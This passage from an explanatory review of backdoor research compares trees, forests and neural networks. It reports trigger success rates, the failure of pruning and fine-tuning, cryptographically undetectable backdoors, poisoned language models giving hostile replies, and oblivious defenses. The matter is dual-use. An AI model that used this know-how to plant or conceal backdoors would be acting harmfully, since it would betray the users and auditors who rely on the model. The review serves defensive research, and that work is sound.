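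The network made roughly 200 more errors on 10,000 test images, while the tree made about ten more. The type of model may not explain the whole gap, because the triggers also differ. The tree rules set a few random pixels to random gray levels, while the network's trigger is a square covering 16 pixels. On other image datasets, the hand-edited networks lost zero to three percentage points of accuracy, and the trigger worked on 96% to 100% of images.

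Hong and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors. Fine-tuning, or training the network a little longer on clean data, lowered the trigger's success rate by at most about 11 percentage points. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of the network that clean images activate least, then fine-tunes the rest. When fine-pruning had lowered clean accuracy by five points, the trigger still worked on 81% to 96% of images.

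Finding a backdoor in a neural network has been compared to finding malicious code in a compiled program. No tool can find every possible backdoor, although for any particular one there is some test that would reveal it. One proposal is for suppliers to prove instead that they followed an agreed training procedure, but such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large networks.

They also consider networks that people can interpret, but doubt these would be useful, because anyone who understood a model line by line could write an ordinary program instead. Small decision trees are an exception, because a training algorithm uses the data to find thresholds that a programmer might not have guessed, and a person can still read the tree.

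### The same trigger in a forest and a network

Bachl and colleagues put the same trigger into both kinds of model, using the same training data. The trigger slightly changes the time-to-live value of one packet so that the model classifies a network attack as normal traffic. The table shows the results in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Attacks detected | Triggered attacks classified as normal |
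|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 99.0 | 85.0 | 100 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network | 98.9 | 82.9 | 99.8 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Forest | 99.7 | 99.3 | 100 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Network | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100 |

Bachl and colleagues found that the forest and the neural network both learned the trigger almost perfectly. The models differed only when the researchers tried to remove the backdoor. Deleting rarely used leaves removed most of it from the forest.

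Deleting the neurons that clean validation data activated least did not remove the backdoor from the neural network, whether it was done in all layers, only in the first or only in the last. Deleting too many neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic.

The researchers looked for other explanations for why pruning had failed. They ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly, and checked whether the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. They also reversed the trigger so that it made normal traffic look like an attack, in case the backdoor survived because the data contained so few attacks. Pruning still did not remove the backdoor in any of these tests.

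Finally, Bachl and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's activity correlated with the presence of the trigger. If some neurons handled only the trigger and the rest only ordinary traffic, the correlations would all be close to one or zero. Many were in between, so they concluded that most neurons serve both. This evidence is indirect, because the correlations don't measure how much each neuron contributes to the output, but it is consistent with the failure of pruning.

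Deleting leaves works better than deleting neurons because each input reaches only one leaf per tree. Deleting a leaf that no clean input reaches therefore doesn't change any clean prediction. A neuron usually responds to many different inputs, so deleting it can change the output for all of them.

Fine-tuning eventually made the network's backdoor slightly less effective, but only after more passes through the data than the original training had taken, so training a new network would have taken less computation. Fine-pruning had a visible effect only when limited to the first layer, and mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. Bachl and colleagues attribute this effect to their very simple trigger and doubt that the approach would work in general.

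This is a single trigger in one design of network, so it does not show that networks are always harder to clean than forests.

### Newer defenses for networks

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) got similar results in a much larger test. In *SoK*, they reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 of these defenses, using five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets.

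Some defenses worked well on easy data. On MNIST, the best one kept clean accuracy at about 99% and reduced the trigger's success rate to below 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has small color photographs in 100 classes, the trigger still worked about a quarter of the time against the best defense overall.

On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Metasift was the only defense that reduced the trigger's success rate to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. The other defenses either let the trigger keep working or made the network useless for ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, however, average clean accuracy with Metasift was only about 13%, even when the data wasn't poisoned.

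Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, so some defenses might have worked better with careful tuning. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor, or what kind, would struggle to choose better settings.

Metasift inspects the training data before training begins. It can help a company that trains its own network on data from strangers, but it cannot help the buyer of a finished network or catch later changes to the weights. Deleting rarely used leaves from a forest requires only the model and some clean data, but nobody seems to have tested that method on anything like this scale, so there is far less evidence for its advantage.

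### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Defenses may also fail because some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

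Their first construction works for any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. The guarantee does not cover an inspector who reads the model.

Their other constructions remain hidden even from an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. These constructions work for two simple kinds of model, which are random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. They assume that certain problems about lattices or about finding hidden structure in random data are hard to solve.

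A backdoor can be undetectable without being powerful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model even better than the backdoor does.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the idea to standard image classifiers that are already trained. Their trigger is a small change the attacker can add to any image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

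The proof assumes that sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. It compares the altered network with a clean network whose weights contain random noise, not with the original, and an inspector might reject both because of the noise. Clean accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who knew the original accuracy would notice the larger losses. The guarantee holds as layers become ever wider, so it doesn't rule out such clues in a particular network.

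Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of deep networks. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, with m much smaller than n. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that close values stay close and distant values stay apart. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two main quantities are

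chance of telling the altered network from an honest one, beyond guessing ≤ √(m/n)

strength of the backdoor ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. If a network compresses 10,000 values into 100, the first quantity is about 0.1 and the second about 10²⁷/β. The first limit is statistical, so it holds even for an inspector with unlimited computing power.

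This backdoor is a secret pattern that its owner can add to any input, changing the input considerably but the output hardly at all. It does not force a label. Its strength is how much closer the two outputs are than those of any pair of inputs an outsider could efficiently find, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. Networks of this kind without a planted backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are. In a decision tree, the same property would be unremarkable, because all inputs that reach the same leaf get exactly the same output.

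### Why poisoned labels cannot keep a secret

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only influence a network through labeled examples is less able to hide a backdoor, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

The attacker's training procedure takes labeled examples, some with the trigger and some without, and produces a model that detects the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get a model that also detects it. If no efficient procedure can learn the trigger from examples, the attacker can't plant it by training on examples either.

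The paper tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to give a fixed hostile reply when a secret condition held. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both became more reliable as the number of examples grew. When the condition was a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender still has to obtain the labeled examples, including some with the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The result also does not cover changes made directly to the weights.

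Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in trees. Their solver recovered all the planted conditions after direct edits, but only some after retraining. A rule edited directly into a tree is readable in the file, whereas one edited into a network can be hidden among its many weights.

### When nobody can recognize the trigger

A user might be able to recognize triggered inputs as they arrive, as with the depth test for single trees, even if an inspector cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. But *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* also proves that no efficient method can recognize triggered inputs for all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which combine "and", "or" and "not" gates.

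The proof makes two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that circuits can be scrambled efficiently in a way that prevents anyone from telling which of two circuits with identical behavior was scrambled. The trigger is a single random input, as in the detection game.

The original model is a scrambled circuit for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The altered circuit gives the opposite output for the trigger and agrees with the original everywhere else. To notice the change, a defender would have to know the correct output for the trigger, but both possible outputs look equally plausible without the key, so no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

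Hong and colleagues extend the result to neural networks by showing that a single neuron can act as an "and", "or" or "not" gate. A network can therefore reproduce any circuit with about as many neurons as the circuit has gates. But this result concerns the hardest possible networks to defend, and networks trained in the ordinary way may be much easier. The scrambling is also still far too inefficient to use in practice.

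### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs even if no one can see them.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting numbers modulo n gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the technique picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three steps is wrong at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

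The same idea works for a suspect model if the true labels follow a simple enough pattern. To label one input, the defender runs the model on other inputs that each look ordinary and combines the outputs. An attacker may have corrupted the model's output on the original input, but cannot have corrupted its outputs on many ordinary inputs without lowering its accuracy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the features. For yes/no features, they can produce an entire clean model if the labels are close to a shallow decision tree or depend on only a few features. The attacker may choose any trigger. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it applies to both networks and forests.

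The assumptions are about the true labels, which the attacker does not control, rather than the model. But people often use forests and deep networks because simpler models fit their data poorly, and in those cases the method gives no guarantee.

A simpler defense is to add random noise to an input several times and take the most common label. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralize a backdoor if the defender knows how far triggered inputs lie from the originals. An attacker can defeat this defense by giving the target label to a whole neighborhood of inputs.

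The thin cuts of a direct edit should be vulnerable to noise, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose both edits to the Iris tree test whether the petal width is between 0.65 and 0.75 cm. If the user adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 cm to a triggered petal width of 0.7 cm, the result stays in that range only 10% of the time, so the flower would usually get its original label. The noise would also cause errors for ordinary flowers near the tree's other thresholds, such as 1.75 cm.

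### Where forests belong

A single tree is easy to analyze, but analyzing a forest can be as hard as analyzing a network in the worst case, because a forest's vote can encode any 3-SAT formula. The arguments below, which are not in the papers, are about whether forests are also complex enough for the cryptographic results about networks and circuits to apply.

A decision forest, like a neural network, can contain a backdoor whose trigger is infeasible to find. Someone with a function that is hard to reverse can use it to write a 3-SAT formula together with a solution that nobody else can feasibly find. Huang and colleagues' construction turns the formula into a forest that outputs True only for solutions, so finding an input that triggers this output would mean reversing the function. But nearly half of the trees in this forest always output False, and the others each test three features.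 The forest would look nothing like one trained on real data, so an inspector could become suspicious without finding the trigger.

The impossibility proof for circuits does not cover forests. A forest can be written as a circuit whose longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the forest's size. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for such circuits.

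Forests are also weaker than these circuits. Consider parity, the question of whether an odd number of yes/no features are "yes". A circuit can compute the parity of 18 features with 17 small blocks of gates, each of which combines two values. A forest needs an enormous number of leaves:

1. Suppose an odd number of trees compute the parity of k features correctly by majority vote. On each of the 2ᵏ possible inputs, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by at least one, so over all inputs they lead by at least 2ᵏ votes.
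2. If a leaf leaves any feature untested, exactly half of its inputs are odd. Its correct and wrong votes cancel out.
3. A leaf that tests all k features receives only one input, so it adds at most one vote to the lead.
4. The forest therefore needs at least 2ᵏ leaves that test every feature.

Computing the parity of 18 features requires 262,144 leaves. A forest of 201 trees with 1,000 leaves each has only 201,000, so it cannot compute this parity.

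A similar calculation shows that forests cannot compute pseudorandom functions when all combinations of yes/no features are equally likely. Each leaf's vote is an average of parities, some with a minus sign. So in a forest with L leaves in total, the parity of some set of features matches the forest's output, or its opposite, on at least a fraction 1/2 + 1/(2L) of all inputs. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds such a match in polynomial time. When the number of features is large, a truly random function almost certainly has no match this good, so the forest's output can be distinguished from random.

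The impossibility proof for circuits needs a pseudorandom function, so it cannot work for forests in this setting. This result is of little practical help to an inspector, because with 201,000 leaves, the match may exceed 50% by only 0.00025 percentage points. The result also doesn't cover numeric or correlated features, which most real tables have, or boosted trees, whose votes don't count equally.

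Forests are therefore harder to check than single trees and easier than neural networks, but a model's size and structure matter as much as its type. A program can exhaustively check a network with a few neurons, while a forest with hundreds of deep trees can be too large for an exact solver.
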